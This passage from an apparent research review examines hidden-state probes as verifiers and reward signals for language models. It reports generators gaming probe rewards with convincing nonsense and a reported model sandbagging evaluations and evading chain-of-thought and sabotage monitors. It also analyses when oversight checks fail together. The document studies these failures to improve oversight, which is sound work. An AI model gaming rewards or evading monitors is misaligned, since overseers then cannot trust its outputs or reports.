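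This test is deliberately hard for the other model. Whether that model answers a question correctly is usually a good clue to whether the first model will, but on these questions it is always misleading. The advantage of a model's own states is therefore good evidence that they contain information specific to that model, but the size of the advantage doesn't apply to ordinary questions. In mathematics, other models' states did as well or better even on this test. They were clearly better in most comparisons on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, although only about 140 to 220 questions were left for each pair of models.

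These results don't establish how well a model's own hidden states rank candidate solutions, because the probes used only the question. A candidate can contain a specific mistake that another model would detect from the text, or one that only the generator's computation reflects. The mathematics result does make a large advantage for the generator seem less likely, since mathematics depends less on factual recall and the written solution includes every step of the reasoning.

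LiLaVe provides the closest test with complete mathematics solutions. Its pooled AUROC on Phi-3.5-mini's solutions was almost the same with Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states as with Phi's own, which suggests that using the generator's own states gives almost no advantage. But pooling mixes solutions to different problems, so much of the similarity could arise because both models' states reflect problem difficulty. Llama is also the larger model, which could offset an advantage from using Phi's own states.

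Villuri and colleagues' yes/no task used conclusions that neither Phi-3.5-mini nor Qwen3-0.6B had written. A probe on Phi's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.964 for Qwen's. The paper doesn't make clear how the researchers fitted the Phi probe. They say it was trained on Qwen's data, but the two models' vectors differ in length. If the 0.990 figure is right, the correct answer was easier to read from the larger model's states than from the smaller one's.

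### Evidence that the states contain more than the output

Two other papers make a stronger case for internal knowledge. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the choice of token matters a great deal. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most useful hidden state is at "Hartford", not at the end of the sentence. The researchers used a language model to locate the exact answer in each response. The table shows the AUROC of several scores on TriviaQA and on a set of mathematics questions:

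| Score | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| probability of "True" when asked to judge the answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| probe, last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

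The probe at the exact answer beat every score based on output probabilities, by 0.04 to 0.21. It also beat the probe at the end of the question, so it wasn't only measuring how hard the question was. These figures compare answers to different questions, because each question had only one response. Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to compare different answers to the same question, and found cases where it favoured the correct answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

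A probe trained on one task worked on another only if both needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Otherwise, it was no better than a score based on logits. The researchers conclude that the models have several separate signals of correctness and no universal one. This is compatible with HSRM's successful transfer from GSM8K to OlympiadBench, since both consist of mathematics problems. These results give little reason to expect that a verifier trained on mathematics would work in other fields, such as law.

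Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that closely fits best-of-N. Their measure is within-problem AUROC, except in how it treats ties. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states beats every score based on its output probabilities.

Researchers tested three models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and a linear classifier scored each answer from the model's hidden states. The researchers compared these scores with the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model gave to "True" when asked to judge the answer. The classifier beat the best of these for all three models, by an average relative margin of 40% (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example).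 The margin was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

This is the best evidence that hidden states can help rank answers to the same question. It also limits the conclusion of Villuri and colleagues, because the classifier beat the model's own true/false judgment, among other scores. The models were about as large as the 8B model for which Villuri and colleagues found almost no gap. The results may differ because checking a conclusion against premises, unlike remembering who wrote a book, requires no outside facts.

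The researchers trained the classifier on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores involved no training, so some of the 40% may come from the labels. They also didn't train a classifier on a different model's states. Those states may also encode who wrote the book, in which case that classifier could rank the answers equally well.

The classifier sometimes recognised a correct answer that the models never produced. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the correct answer by hand. In 9% of all questions, the classifier then ranked it above every wrong answer. Recognising an answer can be easier than recalling it. The model processes the added answer before the classifier scores it, which may bring out an association that the question alone did not. Best-of-N can't benefit in these cases because none of the sampled answers is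 correct.

Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked first improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's most likely answer. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that accuracy could improve by a further 40% if the models could generate the correct answers that the classifier ranks first.

### A test protocol

The experiments above suggest testing any new hidden-state verifier on a pool of candidates from the generator, split by problem into training and test data. The main measures should be within-problem AUROC and best-of-N accuracy. Both compare candidates for the same problem, so a verifier can't score well just by recognizing easy problems. Candidates without a usable answer should be analyzed separately, because a simple rule can reject them.

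The next step is to build three strong baselines from the verifier's training solutions. The first should use visible features such as length, number of steps and formatting. The second should use the generator's output probabilities, including its yes/no margin when asked about each candidate. Both should use the same training loss as the verifier, because a trained scorer has an advantage over an untrained one. The third should be a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the text of the solutions. A text encoder that starts from random weights, like the one in HSRM's input comparison, is too weak.

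Another useful test is whether adding hidden states to a baseline improves it, but combining the two requires some care. In Kirin's early experiments, the hidden states supplied 24,576 numbers per solution and the visible features only a handful. Compressing everything together with principal component analysis left the visible features with about 0.01% of the weight, so they had almost no effect on the combined scorer. Kirin's later tests compressed only the hidden states and added the other features afterwards.

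Researchers should fix the layer, token positions and other settings before looking at the test results. Even then, small choices can matter. When Kirin changed only how it divided the data for cross-validation, the interval for the gain over the difficulty baseline excluded zero in 16 of 31 versions.

The test also needs many problems with both correct and incorrect candidates. Kirin's 43 questions gave an interval of about ±10 percentage points. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, an interval of ±2 points would take about 1,000. Such questions can be rare. A related version of Kirin's model produced both correct and incorrect answers to only 74 of the same 1,164 questions. Even when both scorers rank the same candidates, a few dozen problems will rarely be enough to detect a difference of 0.03.

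The decisive control is to train the same small head on a different model's hidden states for the same candidates. The second model receives each problem and solution as text, and the researcher saves its hidden states at matching places, such as the ends of steps. The two models may split the text into different tokens, so the researcher has to match these places by character. If the two models' hidden states have different numbers of dimensions, the researcher can first reduce both sets to the same number. The labels, loss, training problems and random seeds should be the same for both heads.

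A single comparison can mislead if one model is simply better at mathematics. It is safer to use two generators, A and B, and have each one process both sets of candidates. The invented results below are within-problem AUROCs:

| Source of the hidden states | Candidates written by A | Candidates written by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.70 |

A's hidden states score 0.04 higher than B's on both A's candidates and B's candidates. The average advantage of using a generator's own states is therefore zero, and A's states are just better for ranking candidates from either model. If B's states had scored 0.76 on B's candidates, they would have beaten A's by 0.02, and the average advantage would have been 0.03.

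Even that advantage could come from the output probabilities, because only the generator's states determine how likely it was to write each token. Giving the other model's head the generator's token log-probabilities as extra inputs would test this. If the advantage disappears, the generator's internal states add nothing beyond those probabilities and what another model can compute from the text. The verifier would still remove the need to run a second model, but its score would not show that the generator has special access to its own mistakes. If the advantage remains, the results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest looking first at problems that depend on recalled facts.

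## Training the generator against the score

In the best-of-N experiments so far, the generator's weights stayed fixed while a verifier ranked its solutions. A developer could instead train the generator using the score as a reward. This training changes both the text and the hidden states, so a probe that ranked the old solutions well may fail on the new ones.

### How far selection can move the output

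Best-of-N can only return a solution the generator has written. If the generator writes a certain solution with probability p, the chance that it appears among N samples is at most N × p. So however bad the verifier is, a mistake that occurs in one solution in 1,000 can be returned at most 0.8% of the time with eight candidates and 6.4% with 64. Training the generator against the verifier's score has no such limit and can make the same mistake the generator's usual answer.

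The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection shifts the whole distribution of outputs. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over outputs from the new distribution, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. To calculate it for best-of-N, let u be the share of the generator's output that scores below the returned solution. For a single random solution, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1), and log u averages −1/N. The divergence is then

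log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.20 nats for eight candidates and 3.17 for 64.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a generator has two outputs, each with probability ½, selection can at most double the probability of the better one. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with N. For long solutions the bound is nearly exact, because the same text rarely appears twice among N samples.

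A small shift can still be harmful, as it was with the text-based reward models that chose worse solutions when given more candidates. But the generator is unharmed, and the operator can switch the verifier off.

### What changes when the score is a reward

One common training method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), has the generator write several solutions to each problem. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other solutions from each solution's reward, then adjusts the generator's weights to make solutions with a positive result more likely. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 become +0.45, −0.15 and −0.30. The adjusted generator writes the next batch, so small changes can build up over many steps.

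The subtraction removes anything the solutions to one problem have in common, including the problem's difficulty. The size of the gaps between scores now matters, whereas best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow if the rewards of the generator's likely outputs barely differ. Their lower bound on the time to reach a given improvement scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times longer. A verifier that ranks every pair correctly, but with tiny gaps, can therefore train the generator more slowly than a less accurate one.

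A more serious problem is that the reward can rise while correctness falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens for a yes/no verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of answers, and a share q of those are wrong, then the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). This falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

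For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 60%, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 40% to 32%.

Moya and colleagues produced an extreme case with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The task was to replace a series of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers had designed the flaw and shown the model how to exploit it beforehand, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. They also proved that the prompts, answers and verdicts recorded during training would look the same if every accepted answer were right, so someone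 has to check correctness separately. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, accuracy reached 95.2%.

The problem is older than hidden-state verifiers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one text-based reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a generator's output against a smaller model, the true score rose and then fell, with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence for the same effect, so the best-of-N figures above can't serve as safe limits for training. Adding a KL penalty to the reward worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the true score at the same divergence.

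### The Countdown experiment

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, used the same hidden-state probe first to select solutions and then as a training reward. The paper is a Stanford course project without peer review, and its reward experiments cover only one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on one task, Countdown. The model gets three or four numbers and must combine them into an equation that equals a target, using each number once. A program scores a correct equation 1, a readable but wrong one 0.1, and anything else 0.

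The researchers first trained the model for 100 RLOO steps on the program's score. They then fitted a logistic regression to the layer-16 hidden state at the marker that closes the reasoning. On new problems, this probe had a pooled AUROC of about 0.98 and a within-problem AUROC of 0.927. Using the probe to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the pooled AUROC was 0.974 and the gain was 8.6 points.

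Next, they replaced the program's score with the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer and trained for another 100 steps. Run A started from the model already trained on correctness, and run B from an earlier version that had only learned to imitate example solutions. The program still scored every solution, but its scores did not affect training.

| | Probe score in training | Program's score in training | First-answer accuracy on test problems |
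|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.32 | 55.0% → 23.6% |
| Run B | 0.47 → 0.99 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 29.0% → 7.3% |

The last column counts only the first answer in each solution, because the model often wrote several. The paper's summary gives losses of 25 points for run A and 22 for run B, but the first figure is the fall in training score and the second is the fall in first-answer accuracy. Run A's first-answer accuracy fell by 31 points.

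Training did little harm in run A for about 30 steps, but then the probe's score rose steeply as the program's score fell. In run B, the two scores had already diverged by step 20. Judged by the probe's score alone, both runs would have appeared to progress steadily, run A after a brief dip.

Yeung and Ramaswamy think the probe had partly learned to recognise a style. They counted seven kinds of stock phrasing, such as "step by step" and "therefore". The model trained on correctness used an average of 2.0 per solution, and solutions with more of them were more often correct (a correlation of 0.32). After run B, the average was 4.3, every solution had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. Asked in one case to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model gave orderly-looking reasoning and answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test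 whether rewriting solutions in another style changed the probe's score. Run A also reached a score of 0.99, but by writing many answers per solution.

### Steering along the probe's direction

A probe can predict correctness from a direction in the hidden states that has no influence on what the model writes. To test for influence, Yeung and Ramaswamy added a vector along the probe's direction at the end of the reasoning and let the model continue. For comparison, they added a random vector of the same length. They repeated this at three strengths, α, measured as multiples of the average length of a hidden state, and used about 100 partly written solutions each time. The table shows accuracy with the probe's direction minus accuracy with the random one:

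| Model and direction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before probe training, probe direction | −7.2 points | +2.1 | −3.1 |
| after run A, probe direction | +4.1 | +8.3 | −5.2 |
| after run A, another direction related to correctness | −1.6 | −1.5 | 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that training gave the probe's direction some control over the model's answers, and that this was specific to the direction they had rewarded. The evidence for this is weak. The 8.3-point gap between steering with the probe's direction and steering with the random vector amounts to about eight solutions, and the differences before training were nearly as large in the other direction. Most of the gap also comes from the random vector, which lowered accuracy after run A from 23.7% without steering to 17.0%, while the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. The collapse in accuracy during training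 is much better supported than this change in influence.

### Three safer ways to use the probe in training

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose three designs that keep the program's score in the reward. In the first, the probe supplies only the baseline, the amount RLOO subtracts from each reward. This baseline would be the average probe score of the other solutions instead of their average reward. Subtracting a number b that doesn't depend on the current solution contributes, on average, b times the gradient of the total probability of all solutions. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the average update doesn't change. Training therefore doesn't reward the generator for raising the probe's score. The argument is sound, but the researchers did not run the experiment, and a poor baseline could still make training noisier.

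They did test the second design, which multiplies the program's score by the probe's, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1. Accuracy did not collapse. After 100 training steps from the imitation-trained model, first-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the program's score alone. The difference was not significant when they counted one solution per problem (p ≈ 0.18).

Limiting the reward for wrong answers doesn't guarantee that correct ones receive more. A correct solution with a probe score of 0.05 receives 0.05, while a wrong one with a probe score of 0.99 receives 0.099. Giving wrong answers zero would remove this problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, similarly recommends giving rewards based on a model's behaviour only when the answer is correct. In its example, the model received those rewards whether or not its answer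 was correct, and by step 1,302 its total reward was still rising while accuracy fell.

The third design, also tested, generates eight solutions per problem and trains the model on only the four with the highest probe scores. The program's score remains the reward. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, again not significantly above 58.3%. The average number of answers per solution fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which the researchers describe as the model learning to commit early and get it right. But that average means at least 9% of solutions contained no answer.

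All three designs need a way to check answers during training. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that these designs matter even more for tasks without a verifier, such as open-ended writing, but on such tasks the designs would have no trustworthy score to combine with the probe's.

### Training on features of a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. The researchers, at the company Goodfire, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. One pair of probes finds claims that are probably false. The model then has to keep, retract or correct each one, and another pair of probes scores its retractions and corrections. The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web.

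The complete system, which also used the probes to choose the best of 32 proposed corrections or retractions, made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, according to Gemini. The researchers attribute 10 percentage points of this reduction to the model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 to the corrections and retractions themselves, and 35 to how inserting them into the text changed the rest of the answer. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model already made about 31% fewer false claims, so training accounts for perhaps half of the total reduction.

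Several checks suggest that the model did more than learn to score well on the probes. As training went on, Gemini judged more of the corrections and retractions successful. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 versus 63.6), and its results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. However, Gemini supplied both the labels and the final verdicts, so if the probes had learned any of Gemini's errors, those errors would have counted as successes. The researchers checked some of Gemini's verdicts by hand.

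During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. After training, the probes chose successful corrections and retractions about as often when they read the trained model's own hidden states as when they read the frozen copy's, though Prasad and colleagues tested this with only one random seed. The reward also included scores for legibility and staying on topic, which made it harder to earn a high reward with strange text. The researchers conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes in this case, but say that further training might change that.

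### Which model the probe reads

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also from Goodfire, separate two effects of training on a probe's score. Training can change which texts the generator writes, and it can change the score of a fixed text by changing the hidden states. Which of these can happen depends on the model that the probe reads:

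| The probe reads | Score of a fixed text | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| a frozen copy | never changes | different text |
| the current generator, with the score as a plain number | can drift | different text, or drift in the hidden states |
| the current generator, with gradients flowing through the score | training pushes it up | different text, or a direct change to the hidden states |

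The second arrangement is easy to mistake for the first. Blocking gradients stops training from adjusting the hidden states directly to raise the probe's score, but the generator's weights still change at every step, and its hidden states change with them.

Fel and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with a probe that detects reward hacking, which is earning the reward without solving the problem. When gradients flowed through the probe's score, training suppressed the hacking but also made the original probe much worse at detecting it. A new linear probe on the trained model's hidden states worked well again, so the information was still present but in a different direction. Without those gradients, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

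In another test, the researchers trained a model to give less harmful answers. Training with a probe on a frozen copy of the model led to less harmful answers, at the same level of usefulness, than training with probes that the researchers kept updating. They also computed the frozen probe's direction differently, as the difference between two averages, so freezing may not explain the whole gain.

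Updating the probe can help it track a signal that changes as the generator trains, but updating a correctness probe requires new solutions with reliable labels. A developer who has those labels could use them to reward correctness directly.

Using a frozen copy of the original generator removes the risk of drift, but the copy's hidden states depend only on the text it receives. The verifier is then effectively a text-based reward model, and it can still give high scores to bad text, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Most of the saving in computation also disappears, because the copy has to process every solution again.

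The Stanford project combined these arrangements. Its probe read the hidden states of a reference model that the paper calls frozen, but the researchers reloaded that model from the latest checkpoint every round. The hidden states the probe read therefore changed as the generator trained. The failure could come from misleading text, changes in the hidden states, or both. Scoring the final solutions with the original model and the same probe would help separate these causes, but the paper doesn't report this test.

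The frozen copy may not be the reason for Goodfire's success, because the two projects also differ in model size, task, probes and the extra terms in the reward. Repeating the Countdown runs with a copy that stays frozen throughout would show whether freezing is enough to stop the generator from learning to write convincing nonsense.

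## Relying on a model's internal states for oversight

A developer who never trains on a hidden-state score could still use it for oversight, to flag outputs that are wrong or misleading. This is harder than best-of-N selection, which only requires ranking the candidates for one problem and returns one of them even if all eight are wrong. Oversight requires judging a single output, often with nothing to compare it with, and sometimes when nobody can check the work.

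When a model writes something that contradicts what it has computed, its hidden states may contain evidence that the text leaves out, which makes internal scores attractive for oversight. With an ordinary mistake, however, the right answer may appear nowhere in the model's computation. Nearly all the wrong solutions in the experiments above were ordinary mistakes, so good results on mathematics are weak evidence that the same scorer would detect deception.

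### The case for internal scores

The first advantage is that scoring takes little computation. HSRM adds only about 0.0003% to the computation that a 14B generator uses to write a solution, so an operator can score every output. A large text-based verifier might take too much computation to run on more than a sample.

Checking the warnings from a hidden-state scorer takes more work than running it, and most of them can be false when bad outputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, and the scorer flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It then flags 80 bad outputs and 495 good ones, so about 14% of its warnings are right. The warnings are still useful because a person or a slower verifier has 575 outputs to read instead of 10,000.

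A second advantage is that the score doesn't depend on a reader finding the solution convincing. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, reports that in about 60–65% of their errors, its three best judges accepted a wrong answer, though that share also depends on how many of the solutions were wrong. Style can still affect a hidden-state score, because the generator's vectors encode the wording too. In the Countdown experiment, a generator trained on the score wrote orderly nonsense that scored highly.

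Finally, written reasoning may become a weaker guide to a model's behaviour. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that this monitoring works less well than it did for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

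These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and reports finding no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. It still concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. That conclusion is a good reason to study hidden states, but it isn't evidence that a hidden-state score would have caught what the monitors missed.

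Changes in architecture could add to the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which reuses its layers, as does the model in Kirin's experiments. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until models reason in steps that people can't read at all. Hidden states would then be one of the few things left to inspect.

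### When two checks make the same mistakes

If a generator has learned a false fact or consistently misreads a type of problem, its hidden states for a wrong solution may resemble those for a correct one, so a verifier that reads them may miss the error. A second verifier helps only if it catches some of the errors that the first one misses.

Suppose a hidden-state scorer and a text-based verifier each miss 20% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they fail on the same outputs, both miss 20%, and the second check adds no protection. For a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ:

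| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Out of 1,000 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 40 |
| 0.21 | 7.4% | 74 |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 102 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 200 |

The two middle values are measured average correlations between the errors of language models acting as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports 0.21 for a panel of ten, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 for a panel of nine. A panel of n judges with average correlation ρ carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 3.5 for the first panel and 2.2 for the second. All nine judges in the second panel were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

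Better judges don't necessarily solve this. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. Using a different kind of judge may not solve it either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

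These correlations are only a rough guide to a hidden-state scorer paired with a text-based verifier, because they describe judges that read text and cover wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances. There is some reason to expect more overlap between a hidden-state scorer and the model it scores, since the scorer depends on that model's computation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would give the same wrong answer itself, which inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own family.

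*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tests whether scores computed from hidden states track an answer's correctness or the model's own opinion of it. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors. Lu saved the hidden state at the end of each answer, then separately asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. The model's opinion usually matches the answer's actual correctness, so a probe trained on correctness could be detecting either one. The informative cases are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it accepts.

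The invented scores below show why a good AUROC can hide the difference. Being correct adds 1 to the score and being wrong subtracts 1, while the model's acceptance adds 2 and its rejection subtracts 2:

| Answer | Model's own verdict | Number of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | accepts | 90 | +3 |
| correct | rejects | 10 | −1 |
| wrong | accepts | 20 | +1 |
| wrong | rejects | 80 | −3 |

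The score puts only 10 × 20 = 200 of the 10,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0.98. Best-of-N would work well too, because a candidate that scores +3 ranks above all the wrong ones. But with a threshold of zero, all 20 wrong answers that the model accepts would pass. Asking the model "is this right?" would miss the same 20, so the probe would flag no wrong answers that the question misses.

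Lu found this pattern in real hidden states. The simplest test used the average difference between the hidden states of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, much as a linear version of HSRM would. Lu computed this direction on one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons (four models, with transfer tested both ways), it tended to rank wrong answers that the model accepted above correct ones that it rejected. Lu then separated the directions for self-judgement and correctness. The self-judgement direction transferred between subjects for every model, while the correctness direction did worse than chance every time.

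The study covers only answers that the model itself judged correct or incorrect with a probability of at least 0.7, and it doesn't estimate how common the conflicts are in ordinary use. It also uses differences between averages, whereas a trained scorer such as HSRM might give more weight to correctness, particularly on the subject it was trained on. Even so, the result suggests that a score can transfer to a new subject without measuring truth.

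Some factual errors are also hard to detect because the learned associations that cause them can produce true statements too. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago, and so correctly says he studied there but wrongly says he was born there. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as an error from a learned association if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average.

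For Llama 3 8B, existing detection methods separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Associated errors made up 16% of wrong answers overall, but about 29% for the most widely known subjects, which people probably ask about more often. Some of the difficulty comes from the definition of associated errors, which selects errors whose internal processing resembles that of correct answers. But Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the model, so the definition doesn't explain all of the difficulty.

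A second check can still be useful if it misses only some of the same errors as the first. Guo and colleagues gained accuracy on two of three mathematics datasets by combining SWIFT with text-based reward models, which would be unlikely if the two methods failed on exactly the same candidates. An operator can also choose a second check that uses different evidence. A program that recalculates an answer, or a search that finds Obama's birthplace, can expose an error that leaves no trace in the generator's hidden states. The operator can measure how much the second check adds by counting the wrong outputs that both checks miss.

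### Labels for things people can't check

A scorer learns from labels, which are reliable only where someone can check the answer, but oversight matters most where nobody can. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why a scorer trained on checkable answers may not score uncheckable ones reliably.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a planned series of actions. People approve a plan if the forecast video looks good. Some plans could let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To forecast that video accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, and the problem is how to extract that information.

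An obvious approach is to add a second output, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" This is close to a hidden-state verifier, where the generator corresponds to the predictor and the scorer to the reporter. People train the reporter on simple scenarios where they are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

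Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into an answer, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers in every scenario that people can judge correctly. When the tampering is invisible to people, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The training data contain no such scenarios, so the training loss doesn't favour the translator.

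Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If people label 1,000 scenarios and get 30 wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect translator matches only 970, so training rewards copying the mistakes. The keyword labels in Villuri and colleagues' first experiment rewarded a similar shortcut.

If experts supply the labels and a polished argument can fool them, the scorer may learn to detect what looks correct to experts. School mathematics mostly avoids this problem because an answer key decides the label, but a long proof, a security review or a plan for running a company has no such key. HSRM's transfer from GSM8K to OlympiadBench doesn't test for the problem because both datasets have reliable answers.

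Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work in the worst case, and they don't claim that the simulator is the likely outcome. They find it plausible that the most natural way to answer is to translate what the predictor already represents. The small size of hidden-state scorers seems to support this, since two million weights can't simulate an expert from scratch. But a generator trained on human writing may already represent what a reader would conclude, and a small scorer could use that as easily as the truth. Lu's results also raise the possibility that the scorer follows the generator's own verdict.

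Researchers could test whether a scorer has learned to predict correctness or only the verdicts of the checker that labelled its training data. They could train the scorer on labels from a weak checker with known mistakes, such as a small language model that marks competition mathematics, and then compare its verdicts with the true answers on the problems the checker gets wrong. If the scorer repeats the checker's mistakes, it has learned to predict the checker. If it gets those problems right, the result would be encouraging but couldn't settle what happens on problems that humans can't check.

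### A score gives no reasons

A reader can't tell from a hidden-state score of 0.3 what is wrong with a solution. If a text-based verifier writes that step 4 divides by x − 2 although x could be 2, a reader can check the step and correct it or reject the criticism. Being able to check the criticism matters when someone has to justify a decision or wants to challenge the rejection of their solution.

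A verifier's written critique may not give the actual reason for its verdict. This often does little harm, because a claim about a particular step is true or false however the verifier reached it. It matters more when the critique approves a solution, because a statement like "every step follows" gives the reader nothing specific to test, and most of the errors in *SLMJury* were wrong approvals.

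ReProbe's step scores and SWIFT's token scores narrow down where to look, but they don't give a reason for the score. A sensible approach is to use internal scores to select outputs for review, and to require a reason that someone can check before acting on the result.

### Access for outside auditors

An outside auditor normally can't see a commercial model's activations. The developer can compute and report the score, but then the auditor has to trust the organisation under audit. The auditor could instead use the version of SWIFT that needs only the generator's output logits, which some closed services provide.

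The table compares its accuracy on MATH, averaged over three generators, with that of the best of the six released text-based reward models. A single attempt is right 45.7% of the time.

| Scorer | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, hidden states | 54.3% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| SWIFT, logits only | 50.7% | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Skywork, text | 50.9% | 53.3% | 54.6% |

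The logit version keeps about 60% of the gain over a single attempt and does about as well as Skywork, a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues tested it on open models. Its accuracy on a commercial service would depend on which logits the service returns, and an auditor would also need labelled solutions from that service to train the logit version.

An auditor with access to the model's logits could also use its yes/no margin for each output, but Villuri and colleagues found that the right threshold depends on the wording of the question. With the smallest model, a threshold fitted to one wording gave 77% to 83% accuracy on wordings with a similar bias towards "yes", and 63% to 75% where the bias differed more. Arbitrary answer labels could be worse. When they told the 4B model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, one ordering of the options made it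 rank supported conclusions below unsupported ones almost every time (AUROC 0.03).

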